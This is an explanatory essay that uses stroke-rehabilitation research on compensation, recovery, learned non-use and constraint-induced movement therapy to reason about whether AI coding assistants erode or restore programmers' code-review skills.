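# AI assistants that compensate for their users and assistants that restore their users' skills

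## Compensation and recovery, and how the distinction applies to AI assistants

A person who has just had a stroke often cannot move a glass across a table with the weakened arm, so they use the good one. Rehabilitation medicine calls this compensation, which means reaching the goal another way while the original ability stays weak. If the weak arm can move the glass again some weeks later, that is recovery, the return of the original ability. The distinction matters for treatment because a therapist's time can go to training either the good arm or the weak one.

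People who work with AI assistants (chatbots, coding agents and similar tools built on large language models) seem to be in a similar position. An assistant can write a report or find a bug whether or not its user could have done so alone, and the user's own skill may meanwhile grow, stay the same or fade. Researchers have begun to ask which of these happens, and whether developers could build assistants that restore a skill as well as assistants that substitute for it. Clinical practice is a good place to start because clinicians have been developing the vocabulary of compensation and recovery for decades, though they still argue about it.

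### What the words mean in the clinic

The closest thing to an official definition came from a 2016 meeting of stroke researchers in Philadelphia. In *Agreed definitions and a shared vision for new standards*, Bernhardt, Hayward and colleagues (2017) define true recovery as the return of some or all of the behaviours a person had before the injury. Compensation is reaching a goal through a new approach instead of the old ones. It doesn't require repair of the brain, though it may require learning. It also isn't limited to movement. A patient who has lost speech and points at a communication board is compensating. Bernhardt and colleagues also complain that trials commonly use an outcome measure that cannot distinguish recovery from compensation, so researchers can find that a treatment works without knowing how.

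The level at which one looks for compensation or recovery also matters. Clinicians usually set their goals within the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF)*, which all 191 WHO member states endorsed in 2001. It has three levels. Body functions are the workings of the body's systems, including the mind, such as muscle power, balance and memory. An activity is a task a person carries out, such as walking. Participation is involvement in a life situation, such as holding a job.

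A short guide to the framework, WHO's *The ICF* (2024), illustrates the levels with two men who have spinal cord injuries and difficulty walking. One cannot take full part in work or use public transport because the buildings and vehicles are inaccessible to him. The other has no problems with employment, sport or leisure, thanks to technology, building design and his family. Compensation has fully succeeded for the second man at the level of participation, even though his spinal cord has not recovered.

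### Why the label depends on the task

Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026), in *How deep is your recovery?*, argue that whether something counts as "recovery" or "compensation" depends on how the task is defined. A patient who moves a glass with the unaffected arm has recovered that general function if the task is to move the glass, but is compensating if the task is to move it with the affected arm. Likewise, a wheelchair restores locomotion but compensates for the loss of walking.

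The distinction between recovery and compensation is hard to apply even when everyone agrees that the affected arm must do the task. Healthy people reach for a glass by flexing the shoulder and straightening the elbow, usually while leaning forward a little. Some stroke patients hardly extend the arm and instead lean the trunk forward until the hand reaches the glass. They can move the glass, and the hand reaches its target, so both the goal and the hand's movement have recovered, but the trunk is compensating for an elbow that has not. Whether the reach counts as recovery or compensation therefore depends on which part of it one measures.

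Caronni and colleagues therefore divide the motor system into six layers, or strata, from top to bottom: behaviour, the movement of the hand, the mechanics of the joints, muscle activity, neural circuits and single neurons. They define recovery as the return of a measurable variable in one layer to its normal range during a stated task, though in places they count any measurable improvement, which is a much lower standard. Compensation is a change within a layer that makes up for a variable that has not recovered, and it often allows a higher layer to recover. At the level of single neurons there is only compensation, because lost neurons do not grow back in meaningful numbers and the surviving ones take over their work.

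Caronni and colleagues would therefore have clinicians ask how deep a patient's recovery goes, rather than whether it is recovery or compensation. The answer matters when two treatments do equally well in daily life, because Caronni and colleagues then prefer the one that also restored some underlying function. They consider a therapy clinically irrelevant if it makes a motor pathway more excitable but doesn't change the patient's daily life.

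An older and stricter account, by Levin, Kleim and Wolf, reserves the word "recovery" for patients who perform the task in the same way as healthy people. Caronni and colleagues object that nobody could verify the return of every movement variable at once. That seems right, but by their definition a person in a wheelchair has recovered locomotion, and a reader could not tell from the word that the person's legs are as weak as before. The distinction between compensation and recovery still works as long as one names the task each time and uses "recovery" to mean that the person can again do it in the original way.

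Depth is also hard to see from outside. Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke*, point out that the standard arm tests score whether the patient completes the task, but not how. They asked 22 experienced therapists to watch videos of seven patients drinking from a glass and to rate the compensation in each part of the body from 0 to 100. The therapists agreed fairly well about reaching and drinking, but poorly about smoothness and the coordination between joints. The estimates were so uncertain that they advise against using such ratings alone as the standard for training software to detect compensation. If trained observers struggle to spot compensation in an arm they are watching, a manager who sees only finished work has little chance of spotting it there.

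### A programmer who reviews code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program, looks for bugs, and approves the change or sends it back. An AI assistant could read the change first and give the reviewer a list of what it finds.

Assistants that review code are good at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best assistant in July 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of those they had missed. On one large company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because the bugs there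 more often required knowledge of the wider project. The test included only bugs that people eventually found, so it doesn't measure how well the assistants find bugs that everyone has missed.

A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how an AI reviewer can miss a bug. It used short Python functions with one planted bug each. The reviewer caught all the textbook errors, such as an off-by-one mistake in splitting results into pages. Another function interpolated a rate between known values, but used the wrong method for its setting. In all five runs, the reviewer commented on an assumption about sorting instead and passed the implementation as correct. The code was tidy and its logic was sound, but recognizing the error required knowing a convention that nobody had written into the code.

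The glass problem also applies to code review. If the task is to get the review done, a programmer with an assistant can do it, quite possibly better than before. But completed reviews don't show whether the programmer can find the bug alone. A reviewer who understood every line and one who accepted the assistant's list leave much the same record, but they would score very differently on the interpolation function.

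Code review can be divided into layers, like the leaning patient's movement. On the surface, the change gets reviewed and the bug does not reach customers. Below that is the reviewer's judgement about which lines are wrong. That judgement depends on work such as breaking the problem into parts, following values through the code and running the debugger, and this work depends on knowledge of the system and its conventions. The comparison is loose, since nobody has shown that these layers depend on one another in the orderly way Caronni and colleagues propose for the arm. But the middle layers do seem to change when engineers use an assistant. Those surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) report that they decompose problems less, use the debugger less and read documentation less often when they work with AI. These are their own impressions, and they concern what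 engineers do, which may differ from what they still could do. About as clear a case of success only at the surface as the leaning patient is a developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), who had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar set of technologies and could check how the program behaved but not the code underneath.

Whether an AI assistant has completed a code review depends on what the team counts as part of the review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares human and AI comments across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI comments concern defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers cover those too, but they also ask questions to understand the change, discuss testing and pass on knowledge to colleagues. If a team counts passing on knowledge as part of the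 review, an AI review that catches the bug is still incomplete.

### Performance with and without the assistant

Two measurements distinguish these verdicts. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the assistant, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does the same or a similar task without it. Suppose a reviewer finds six out of ten planted bugs alone and eight with the assistant. A year later, the reviewer finds four alone and nine with the assistant. Measuring only assisted performance would show the improvement from eight to nine but miss the decline from six to four.

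Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) organise their review of the evidence, *When AI performs, what remains?*, around this separation. They would assess a person's skill separately from the capability of the person and the AI together. For the person, they would measure unassisted work, retention over time, transfer to new problems and the ability to spot an error without a prompt from the AI. For the pair, they would measure joint output, reliability and the quality of oversight. A gain in joint performance is not evidence that the person's own skill has grown or declined. Joint performance also does not always improve. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

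WHO's classification also separates capacity, which is what someone can do in a standardised setting, from what the person actually does in everyday surroundings, and it has optional codes to record whether the person had assistance. A reviewer might find the bug when tested alone but not look for it in everyday work, a gap that resembles what stroke researchers call learned non-use. A test without the assistant would not reveal this gap, because being tested makes the reviewer look.

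Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system's work, detecting its errors and stepping in. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* links safe oversight in ultrasound to people's ability to recognise, without assistance, when the AI is wrong, and their unassisted performance measures that ability.

People can perform poorly without an assistant either because they have lost a skill or because they never developed it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), which is about training doctors, calls the first "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". It also describes "mis-skilling", in which the AI's errors teach the user to do the thing wrongly. A senior reviewer who debugged by hand for ten years and has since let the skill lapse is deskilled. A junior who has had an assistant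 since the first day of work, and so never did the work that teaches debugging, is never-skilled. The two may get identical scores today. Establishing deskilling requires an earlier score from the same person, while establishing never-skilling requires a comparison with people who learned without the assistant. Strictly speaking, only the senior can recover the skill, because the junior never had it and needs to be taught.

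The same person can fall on both sides of this distinction. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, applies the terms to single "illness scripts", the mental patterns doctors use to recognise particular diseases. A doctor could lose one script through disuse and never form another because the AI handled every unfamiliar case. Similarly, the developer who used unfamiliar technologies may well have been an expert in others.

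In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect such a loss to affect learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, but not basic abilities, such as working memory and attention. Skills need practice, so handing the practice to an AI should weaken them. Basic abilities barely improve even with training programmes designed to improve them, and Cash and colleagues take this as a reason to think that disuse will not erode them much. They leave open what decades of AI use, or use from early childhood, might do. On this view, the reviewer who stops debugging may lose that skill but keep the general abilities needed to relearn it.

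### Where the comparison with the clinic is weak

The programmer has no injury. If the ability to find bugs fades, lack of practice is the likely reason, and no dead tissue limits how much can come back. But the programmer cannot count on the spontaneous improvement that most stroke patients get in the early weeks with little or no treatment. Measurement is easier in one respect, because an employer can test reviewers before introducing the assistant. Caronni and colleagues note that nobody can observe the state a patient would have been in without the disease, so clinicians rely on norms from healthy people.

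The aid may also be permanent. A therapist's help ends with the treatment, but a programmer can use an assistant every working day, and unassisted performance can then seem to matter as little as skill at long division does to someone with a calculator. This is a serious objection, and outages are only a partial answer to it. The interpolation function is a better answer, because the assistant was available and had just passed the faulty code as correct. The value of the reviewer's own skill depends less on how often the assistant is unavailable than on how often it makes mistakes that the reviewer could have caught.

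Whether an assistant should compensate for a skill or restore it also depends on what the user wants. Most stroke patients want to regain the use of their arm, but many programmers would be glad never to open a debugger again. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* describes engineers who are focusing on software architecture and directing AI agents instead of learning new technologies, which is reasonable if it proves worthwhile. Riva and colleagues argue more generally that handing over a subtask can itself extend what a person is able to do. A physician who writes the newsletter samirgrovermd thinks never-skilling will almost certainly happen in some areas of medicine, because insisting on manual work is inefficient where a safe and regulated automated solution exists. The questions are then which skills to let go and which to keep at a baseline level for safety. An assistant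 that tutored every user on every task would get this wrong and annoy people. But the answer also affects people other than the programmer reviewing the code, since a missed bug mostly hurts whoever runs the software.

For these reasons, the clinical terms are an analogy when applied to AI, and the analogy needs testing. It suggests that heavy use of an assistant can lower unassisted performance while assisted performance holds up, and that practice with less help can bring the skill back. Experiments can check both predictions. A pattern found in stroke patients is only a reason to look for it in programmers, and most clinical evidence concerns limbs, while code review is a cognitive task. *Neurorehabilitation needs a qualitative perspective* (Demers and Winstein, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,063 trials of physical rehabilitation between 1970 and 2012, against 64 of cognitive rehabilitation.

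Researchers also disagree about whether compensation interferes with recovery, which is the clinical idea most tempting to apply to AI assistants. If it does, each glass a patient moves with the good arm would set back the weak one. Sauerzopf and colleagues treat this as a risk, and Caronni and colleagues cite work to the same effect. Demers and Winstein, who have spent their careers on stroke rehabilitation, write that they know of little or no evidence for it beyond anecdote, and of no study that has tested it rigorously.

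## Trials of stroke therapy: learned non-use and how it is reversed

The worry that compensation interferes with recovery goes back to experiments on monkeys. In 1895 the physiologists Mott and Sherrington cut the sensory nerve roots of one forelimb in monkeys. This removed all feeling from the arm but spared the motor nerves, which carry commands to the muscles. The monkeys permanently stopped using the arm. Sherrington concluded that purposeful movement is built from spinal reflexes, so an arm without sensation, and therefore without reflexes, cannot move purposefully. Neurologists largely accepted this until about 1970.

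The psychologist Edward Taub showed that monkeys could still use the numb arm. He and his co-workers performed the same operation, then either restrained the good arm or trained the numb one. Most of the animals had not used the numb arm for more than six months. As Taub, Uswatte and Mark recount in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (2014), the monkeys began picking things up between thumb and forefinger and pointing fairly accurately at targets. They were clumsy because they could not feel what the hand was doing, but they used the arm for many purposes. After about a week of restraint, they kept using it even when both arms were free.

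The speed of the change matters most for the theory. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* (Taub, Mark and Uswatte, 2014) reports that restraint produced purposeful movement in the monkeys within hours, and training did so within several one-hour sessions. That seems too fast for the nervous system to have healed, so the monkeys must already have had the ability and not been using it. Training also taught grasping to monkeys that had lost sensation at or before birth and had never grasped anything, so it can evidently teach a new skill as well as break a habit of non-use.

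### How the habit forms

Taub called the monkeys' condition learned non-use. On his account, the nervous tissue around the injury is at first less excitable than normal, so the arm does not work. The animal tries to use it and fails, which discourages further attempts. Meanwhile it gets around and feeds itself with the good arm, awkwardly but well enough to earn a reward each time, and this becomes a strong habit. Over the following weeks the tissue recovers its excitability and the arm could move again, but the animal has stopped trying to use it and so never discovers that it can.

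A stroke patient could learn non-use in the same way. In the first week they reach for a glass with the weak arm and knock it over. They learn to use the other hand, and two months later they still do, although the weak arm could now pick up the glass. The weak arm is also still harder to use than it was before the stroke, so they continue to have a reason to avoid it.

Learned non-use explains the monkeys' behavior better than the patients'. The monkeys' motor pathways were intact, whereas a stroke destroys brain tissue, so a patient may neglect an arm simply because it is weak. To establish learned non-use in a patient, researchers must show that the patient can do more with the arm when asked than they do with it at home.

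The theory only partly fits users of AI assistants. An experienced programmer who hands debugging to an assistant is rewarded for using the substitute, but may not have failed at debugging first. A beginner whose own attempts fail while the assistant's succeed is more like Taub's monkeys.

### Restraint and training in small steps

Restraint makes the good arm unavailable, so a monkey can't climb or feed itself without using the numb one. The other remedy, shaping, is a training method from the psychology of reward. The trainer starts with something the learner can almost do and raises the difficulty in small steps as performance improves. Therapists choose tasks to suit each patient's deficit, prompt and demonstrate, give feedback on nearly every attempt, and offer a lot of encouragement.

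Both remedies could fail. The monkey went straight back to ignoring the arm if the experimenters removed the restraint soon after the first purposeful movements, or if they only had the monkey repeat one simple movement. Taub and colleagues thought this happened because the new habit of using the arm was weaker than the old, well-practised habit of ignoring it.

Constraint-induced movement therapy applies both remedies to people. The patient wears a restraint on the good arm and trains the weak one intensively. The restraint seems to contribute least. When Steven Wolf and his co-workers tried a sling without any training, patients improved reliably but only slightly on a laboratory test of arm function, with an effect size of 0.2. Studies that added training reported effects of 0.8 to 1.0 on the same test. The comparison is rough because the studies had different patients, but Taub and colleagues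 themselves now call restraint the least important component and say therapists can do without it if they arrange the training well. Training can make patients use the weak arm without a restraint if it includes tasks that only that arm can complete.

Animal research suggests why making someone use an ability may not be enough to restore it. Nudo (2013), in *Recovery after brain injury*, describes healthy monkeys that retrieved food pellets from wells in a board. One group used only a well big enough for the whole hand, which required no new skill. Another had to get one or two fingers into a very small well. Both groups moved their hands a great deal, but the area of motor cortex that controls the fingers expanded only in the second group. Similarly, in rats, the cortex changed when they learned to reach for pellets but not when they pressed a bar. Nudo concludes that these changes depend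 on acquiring skill, not on use alone. If something similar holds for code review, making programmers review easy changes without the assistant would achieve little.

Patients can do well in the clinic but still use the good arm at home. Taub's group therefore added a "transfer package", which the monkeys had not needed. The patient signs a contract about using the affected arm, keeps a diary, practises assigned tasks at home, and works through obstacles with the therapist, who telephones every week for a month after treatment.

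To separate the effects of shaping and the transfer package, the group gave four sets of patients the same amount of training, with shaping, the transfer package, both or neither. The Wolf Motor Function Test measured what the arm could do when patients tried their best on a series of laboratory tasks. The Motor Activity Log is an interview about how much and how well patients use the arm in 30 everyday activities. Shaping greatly improved what patients could do in the laboratory, and the transfer package made the gains in everyday use 2.4 times as large. In a substudy of only ten people, the weekly telephone calls alone doubled the everyday-use scores six months later.

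So being able to use the arm and actually using it respond to partly different treatments. However, the transfer package includes going through the Motor Activity Log with the patient every day during treatment, and the same log is also used to measure the outcome. Patients who have signed a contract to use the arm, and who answer questions about it daily, may come to report using it more than they do.

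The approach has also worked for language, on a small scale. When a stroke makes their speech halting, some patients gesture or fall silent instead of talking. Therapists discouraged gestures and had such patients play a card game that required spoken requests. The patients played for three hours each weekday over two weeks, and their everyday speech improved by 30%. A later version with a transfer package produced gains of around 300%, but in only six patients. Language is the closest the therapy has come to a cognitive skill like code review, and the evidence is limited.

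### The EXCITE trial

Most of those results come from the laboratory that invented the therapy. The main test elsewhere was EXCITE, a randomised trial at seven American academic centres, reported in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function* (Wolf, Winstein and colleagues, 2006). Taub was one of the investigators, but the assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received.

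The investigators screened 3,626 people and enrolled 222 who had had a first stroke three to nine months earlier. By then most patients have finished standard rehabilitation and spontaneous improvement has slowed. Participants needed some remaining movement in the weak hand. The more able group could bend the wrist back by at least 20 degrees and straighten every finger joint by at least 10. The less able group needed at least 10 degrees at the wrist, the thumb and two other fingers. Patients had to repeat these movements three times in a minute, keep their balance while wearing the restraint, and get on and off the toilet without help. The investigators excluded people with substantial cognitive impairment or severe pain in the arm, and people who already used the weak arm a good deal, since they had little non-use to reverse.

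The 106 patients in the treatment group wore a padded mitt on the good hand for two weeks, including weekends, aiming for 90% of their waking hours. A sensor and timer inside the mitt recorded whether they wore it. Each weekday they trained the weak arm for up to six hours, partly by shaping and partly by doing activities such as eating or writing continuously for 15 to 20 minutes. Afterwards the investigators encouraged them to practise at home for about half an hour a day.

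The other 116 received usual care, which ranged from no treatment to physiotherapy, occupational therapy or a splint. The investigators offered them constraint-induced movement therapy after the year ended.

| Measure | Group | Before | At one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per laboratory task | Therapy | 19.3 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| | Usual care | 24.0 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Amount of everyday use (0 to 5) | Therapy | 1.21 | 2.13 |
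| | Usual care | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| Quality of everyday movement (0 to 5) | Therapy | 1.26 | 2.23 |
| | Usual care | 1.18 | 1.66 |

Time on tasks such as lifting a can or turning a key fell by 52% in the therapy group and 26% in the usual-care group. After adjustment for different starting points, therapy reduced the time by 34% relative to usual care (95% confidence interval 12% to 51%). It also raised the amount of everyday use by 0.43 points more than usual care on the scale from 0 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.80). The effect on use could therefore be substantial or close to nothing. Even after successful treatment, the average patient scored less than half the maximum.

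Everyday use is measured from reports by patients and their carers, but there is some reason to trust these reports. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes on a previous version of the log correlated at 0.91 with changes recorded by motion sensors outside the laboratory.

Losses to follow-up are a larger concern, since only 83 of the 106 therapy patients and 86 of the other 116 completed the year. Raters for the physiotherapy database PEDro gave the trial by Wolf and colleagues 6 points out of 10. They marked it down because of these losses, because the allocation was not concealed, and because patients and therapists inevitably knew who was getting the treatment. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the more severely impaired patients gained less.

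EXCITE's biggest limitation is its comparison group, which may have had no supervised practice, while the treated group had up to 60 hours. The trial shows that the treatment as a whole works better than the care patients ordinarily get, but it cannot show that restraining the good arm caused the difference.

### Later trials and the amount of practice

Two meta-analyses from 2023 reach different conclusions, mostly because they address different questions. *The effect and safety of constraint-induced movement therapy for post-stroke motor dysfunction* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 randomised trials with 2,083 patients. Adding the therapy to conventional rehabilitation raised the amount of everyday use by 0.46 points, much the same as in EXCITE. Patients did no better on a test of finger dexterity, a general measure of independence, or their own ratings of hand function.

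Zhang and colleagues also tested statistically whether there was enough data to rule out a chance finding, and concluded that there was. But that test cannot correct for bias, and they judged 25 of the 44 trials to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for nearly every outcome, including everyday use. The treatments also varied, from half an hour of restraint a day to 90% of waking hours.

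Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Timing and Dose of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy after Stroke*, applied a stricter criterion, including only trials that gave the comparison group an equal dose of conventional therapy. Only six trials qualified, with 169 patients in total. The advantage in everyday use was no longer statistically significant. The pooled standardised difference still favoured the therapy at 0.65, but its confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 1.52, so the effect could be anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. Patients given the therapy did score half a point higher on a 0-to-5 rating of how well they performed the laboratory tasks.

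Six small trials cannot show that the therapy's special features are useless. Taub's group would add that other laboratories usually omit the transfer package and often get gains only a third to a half as large as its own. Still, the well-supported claim is now only that a lot of practice with the weak arm helps people who have some movement left, which is narrower than the theory. Nobody has shown convincingly that restraining the stronger arm adds much to the same amount of good practice.

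### Recovery or more skilful compensation

None of these outcomes shows directly whether the arm has recovered. A patient who turns a key in half the time may have regained control of the wrist or found a quicker way to turn the key with the shoulder. Nudo suggests that even much of the spontaneous improvement after brain injury may be this kind of compensation. *Computational neurorehabilitation* (Reinkensmeyer, Burdet and colleagues, 2016) takes a similar view of patients past the early months. The damage limits how far the impairment can shrink, so later gains often appear to come from learning to compensate, though targeted training may modestly reduce specific impairments.

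Measuring the movement itself should help. *Bimanual Coordination in Individuals Post-stroke*, a systematic review, describes a 2007 trial by Wu and colleagues that did this in 30 patients one to three years after a stroke. After a modified form of the therapy, the time the weak arm took to move, the distance it covered and the time it took to reach top speed all changed significantly. These measures are more detailed than timing alone, but none of them shows how far the patient leaned the trunk, so a patient could reach better with an elbow that still does not straighten.

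Other measurements point to some real recovery. Taub's group found that 44% of joints with an abnormal range of movement before treatment gained more than five degrees. In the trials that Zhang and colleagues pooled, patients who had the therapy scored an average of 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than the comparison groups on the Fugl-Meyer assessment, a 66-point scale of movement, reflexes and coordination. These effects are small. Brain scans by Taub's group showed more grey matter in movement areas after treatment with the transfer package, but the group acknowledges that this could be a cause of better movement, an effect of it, or neither. Learning a new way to compensate might also change the brain, so the scans do not show whether patients recovered movement or learned to compensate.

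The therapy most likely gets patients to use ability they already had and restores a little of what they had lost. It probably also makes them better at compensating. The trials don't show how much each effect contributes.

### Whether non-use itself destroys ability

Strictly speaking, a patient with learned non-use can still use the arm. A further claim is that the arm gets worse from disuse, as athletes and musicians get rusty without practice. In 2016, Reinkensmeyer and colleagues thought this was logical to expect but knew of no research that had documented it. The two meta-analyses can't settle the question because they compare treatments. Answering it requires following patients with similar damage, some who use the affected arm and some who don't. Demers and Winstein's conclusion about the related claim on compensation suggests that this evidence was still missing in 2026, so the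 loss remains a plausible guess.

Some of the trial evidence fits poorly with the theory of learned non-use. Patients in EXCITE's usual-care group used the weak arm little throughout the year, yet they got faster on the laboratory tasks. This is not a clean test of the theory, because some of the patients had therapy, the group's use of the arm rose somewhat, and a quarter of the group dropped out.

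Taub's group reports no correlation between the time since a stroke and the benefit of treatment. One man, who had his stroke at five and received the therapy at 55, improved about as much as the average patient. If non-use steadily wore the ability away, one would expect people like him to have less of it left. But only people who can still move the affected hand are eligible for the therapy, so the figures would leave out anyone whose ability had worn away completely.

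In EXCITE, waiting a year for treatment seems to have postponed the benefit rather than prevented it. *Correlation of Motor-Task Related Brain Activation Changes With Motor Performance Changes*, a 2026 paper on brain imaging in the trial, summarises EXCITE's results as showing that earlier treatment had a larger effect but that outcomes evened out in the long term.

Two claims about reviewers who use AI assistants need separate evidence: that they stop looking for bugs they could still find, and that they lose the ability to find them. The stroke trials give fair support to the idea that people can stop using an ability they have, but almost none to the idea that the ability then fades.

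A year after treatment, Taub's patients with mild to moderate impairment had kept about 90% of their improvement in everyday arm use, while those who started with severe impairment had kept 46%. EXCITE's patients kept all of their gains, and researchers have since used its data to test a model in which patients whose arm function passes a certain threshold keep improving without further therapy. With legs, Taub's group found almost no loss at any level of severity. They suggest this is because walking requires both legs, so the patient has to keep using the weak one, whereas one good arm can do most of what two can. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and legs differ from arms in other ways. But if it is right, relapse depends on how easily a person can get by with the substitute, and people can easily get by with an AI assistant, as these patients can with their good arm.

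### How clinicians choose

A clinician first has to determine whether the arm can respond to training. The therapy requires some existing movement, so the EXCITE trial set a minimum range of movement for the wrist and fingers, measured in degrees. Of the 727 people who completed the trial's physical examination, 505 did not enter the trial. The criteria in ordinary practice can be looser, and Taub's group estimates that at least half of long-term stroke patients with impaired movement could benefit. The group has also treated patients whose hands were clenched and useless, using extra procedures to keep the fingers open. Those patients became able to use the hand to hold paper still while writing, or to steady a toothpaste tube while the other hand unscrewed the cap. That improvement is worth having, but a patient with this level of function who lives alone also needs to learn to dress with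 one hand.

Patients can use a one-handed method of dressing as soon as they learn it, while regaining the use of the weak hand takes weeks or months of effort and the result is uncertain. A patient who must soon manage alone at home, or who tires quickly, may reasonably prefer the one-handed method.

The two aims can also conflict. Learning one-handed methods takes time away from training the weak hand, and each task the good hand takes over removes a chance to practise. Conversely, the mitt takes away the patient's best means of coping for two weeks. Partly for this reason, the EXCITE patients had to be steady on their feet, and Taub's group replaced the original sling with a mitt so that patients could put out the good arm if they fell. A clinician can often combine the two approaches, using one-handed methods for urgent or dangerous tasks and practice with the weak hand for the rest.

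Experts disagree about when to start intensive training. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues consider it most promising in the early months after a stroke, when the brain is unusually changeable. Yang and colleagues recommend waiting at least six months and cite concerns that starting very early could do harm, but their recommendation rests on a few small trials. Zhang and colleagues found benefits at every stage.

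The choice also depends on what a health service can provide. Many patients do not keep up long hours of restraint, so clinicians often use shorter versions, and only some insurers pay for the treatment. Ordinary therapy may offer far too little practice to restore much. *Advances in Stroke Neurorehabilitation* (Gunduz, Bucak and Keser, 2023) cites an observational study in which patients averaged 32 repetitions per clinic session, compared with 300 to 800 in the animal experiments that produce favourable changes in the brain. When an arm fails to improve in ordinary therapy, a clinician cannot easily tell whether it has reached its limit or has had too little practice.

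## Mathematical models of use and skill: why there can be a threshold

Researchers at the University of Southern California suggested that whether more practice would help a weak arm that has stopped improving depends partly on what the patient does once therapy ends. Because everyday use is itself practice, a patient who uses the arm enough should get better at using it and so use it more, while one who uses it too little should get worse and use it even less. If that is right, there is a threshold between the two, and therapy only has to get the patient past it.

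Whether this argument implies a threshold depends on how strongly skill and use affect each other, which is why the researchers built models.

### A simulated stroke

*Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold* (Han, Arbib and Schweighofer, 2008) simulates a person who reaches for targets around a circle with either arm. Each arm has its own motor cortex of 500 neurons. Each neuron fires most for reaches in its preferred direction, and the neurons' combined activity determines which way the hand moves.

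One part of the model learns from reward which arm to choose. It estimates the reward for using each arm in each direction and usually picks the arm with the higher estimate. The reward is larger when the hand heads close to the target, with a small bonus for using the arm on the target's side. After each reach, the model moves its estimate toward the reward it received.

The motor cortex learns from both error and repetition. After a crooked reach, the neurons' preferred directions shift so that the next reach in that direction will be straighter. When a person often tries to reach in a particular direction, the cortex also recruits more neurons for that direction, whether or not the reaches are accurate.

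After 2,000 practice reaches, the simulated person is accurate with both arms. Han and colleagues then simulate a stroke by deleting the neurons in the left cortex that prefer one quarter of the circle, which makes the right arm less accurate in those directions. Over the next 500 reaches, the surviving neurons retune and accuracy recovers a little. But inaccurate reaches earn little reward, so the model switches to the left arm. Use of the right arm falls even as its ability improves, much as in Taub's account of learned non-use.

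Han and colleagues simulate therapy by allowing only the weak arm for a set number of reaches, then restoring free choice for 3,000 more. With 200 therapy reaches, use of the weak arm soon drops back to almost nothing. With 400 it roughly holds steady, and with 800 it keeps rising long after therapy has stopped. They put the threshold at 420 reaches. The prediction that a threshold exists is meaningful for real patients, but the specific number is not. In the model, larger lesions need more therapy to reach the threshold, and for most severe strokes no amount is enough.

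The threshold disappears if Han and colleagues switch off any one of the three kinds of learning. Regardless of the amount of therapy, accuracy declines afterward if they remove learning from error or learning from reward, and improves if they remove learning from repetition. In the full model, reaches in other directions compete for the surviving neurons, so a patient who gets too little therapy gets worse. It isn't clear that anything similar happens to programmers. Learning to direct an AI assistant would have to displace knowledge of debugging, and nobody has shown that it does.

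Han and colleagues suggest a way to find each patient's threshold. The therapist gives a short bout of training, measures how much the patient spontaneously uses the arm, waits several weeks without training, and measures again. If use has risen, therapy can stop. If it is still low or has fallen, the patient gets another bout. In simulations that Reinkensmeyer and colleagues describe, 200 therapy reaches left a simulated patient below the threshold, but repeated cycles of 1,000 free reaches and 100 therapy reaches eventually brought the patient above it. Experiments with real patients were under way in 2016.

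Reinkensmeyer and colleagues also point out that patients in this model either recover fully or not at all. Real patients end up at every level in between.

*Counteracting learned non-use in chronic stroke patients with reinforcement-induced movement therapy* (Rubio Ballester, Maier and colleagues, 2016) extended the model to include the effort of each movement and again found a threshold, which is unsurprising since it started from the same model. It also reported a small trial in which stroke patients had half an hour of virtual-reality training a day for six weeks. For half the patients, the software secretly made the weak arm's movements look larger and more accurate, so that using it seemed more successful. Both groups improved during training, but only the patients with amplified movements kept improving up to the 12-week follow-up. This is what one would expect if success encourages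 use and use builds skill, but the trial had only nine patients in each group and did not test for a threshold.

### Two equations for real patients

*Use It and Improve It or Lose It* (Hidaka, Han and colleagues, 2012) reduced the theory to two equations simple enough to fit to individual patients in the EXCITE trial. Skill is the patient's speed on the laboratory tasks, and use is the self-reported amount of everyday use, both rescaled from 0 to 1. Each step of the model covers four months.

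- skill now = (1 − a) × previous skill + a × previous use
- use now = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × previous skill − d)))

In the first equation, skill moves a fraction *a* of the way toward recent use, so it improves when a patient uses the arm more than their skill would suggest and declines when they use it less. The second equation is an S-shaped curve relating use to skill. Use stays low while skill is poor, climbs steeply over a middle range, and levels off near 1. *d* mainly represents how good the other arm is, so a higher *d* means less use of the weak arm. *c* sets how strongly skill affects use, and Hidaka and colleagues tentatively call it confidence.

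Hidaka and colleagues fitted the equations to 48 patients who had therapy at the start of the trial and complete data for the following two years. Everyday use rose in 14, fell in 12 and did not change in 22. A threshold could produce this split, but so could noise. The researchers counted a trend as a change if its p-value was below 0.25, a lenient standard by which about 12 of the 48 patients would seem to change even if none did.

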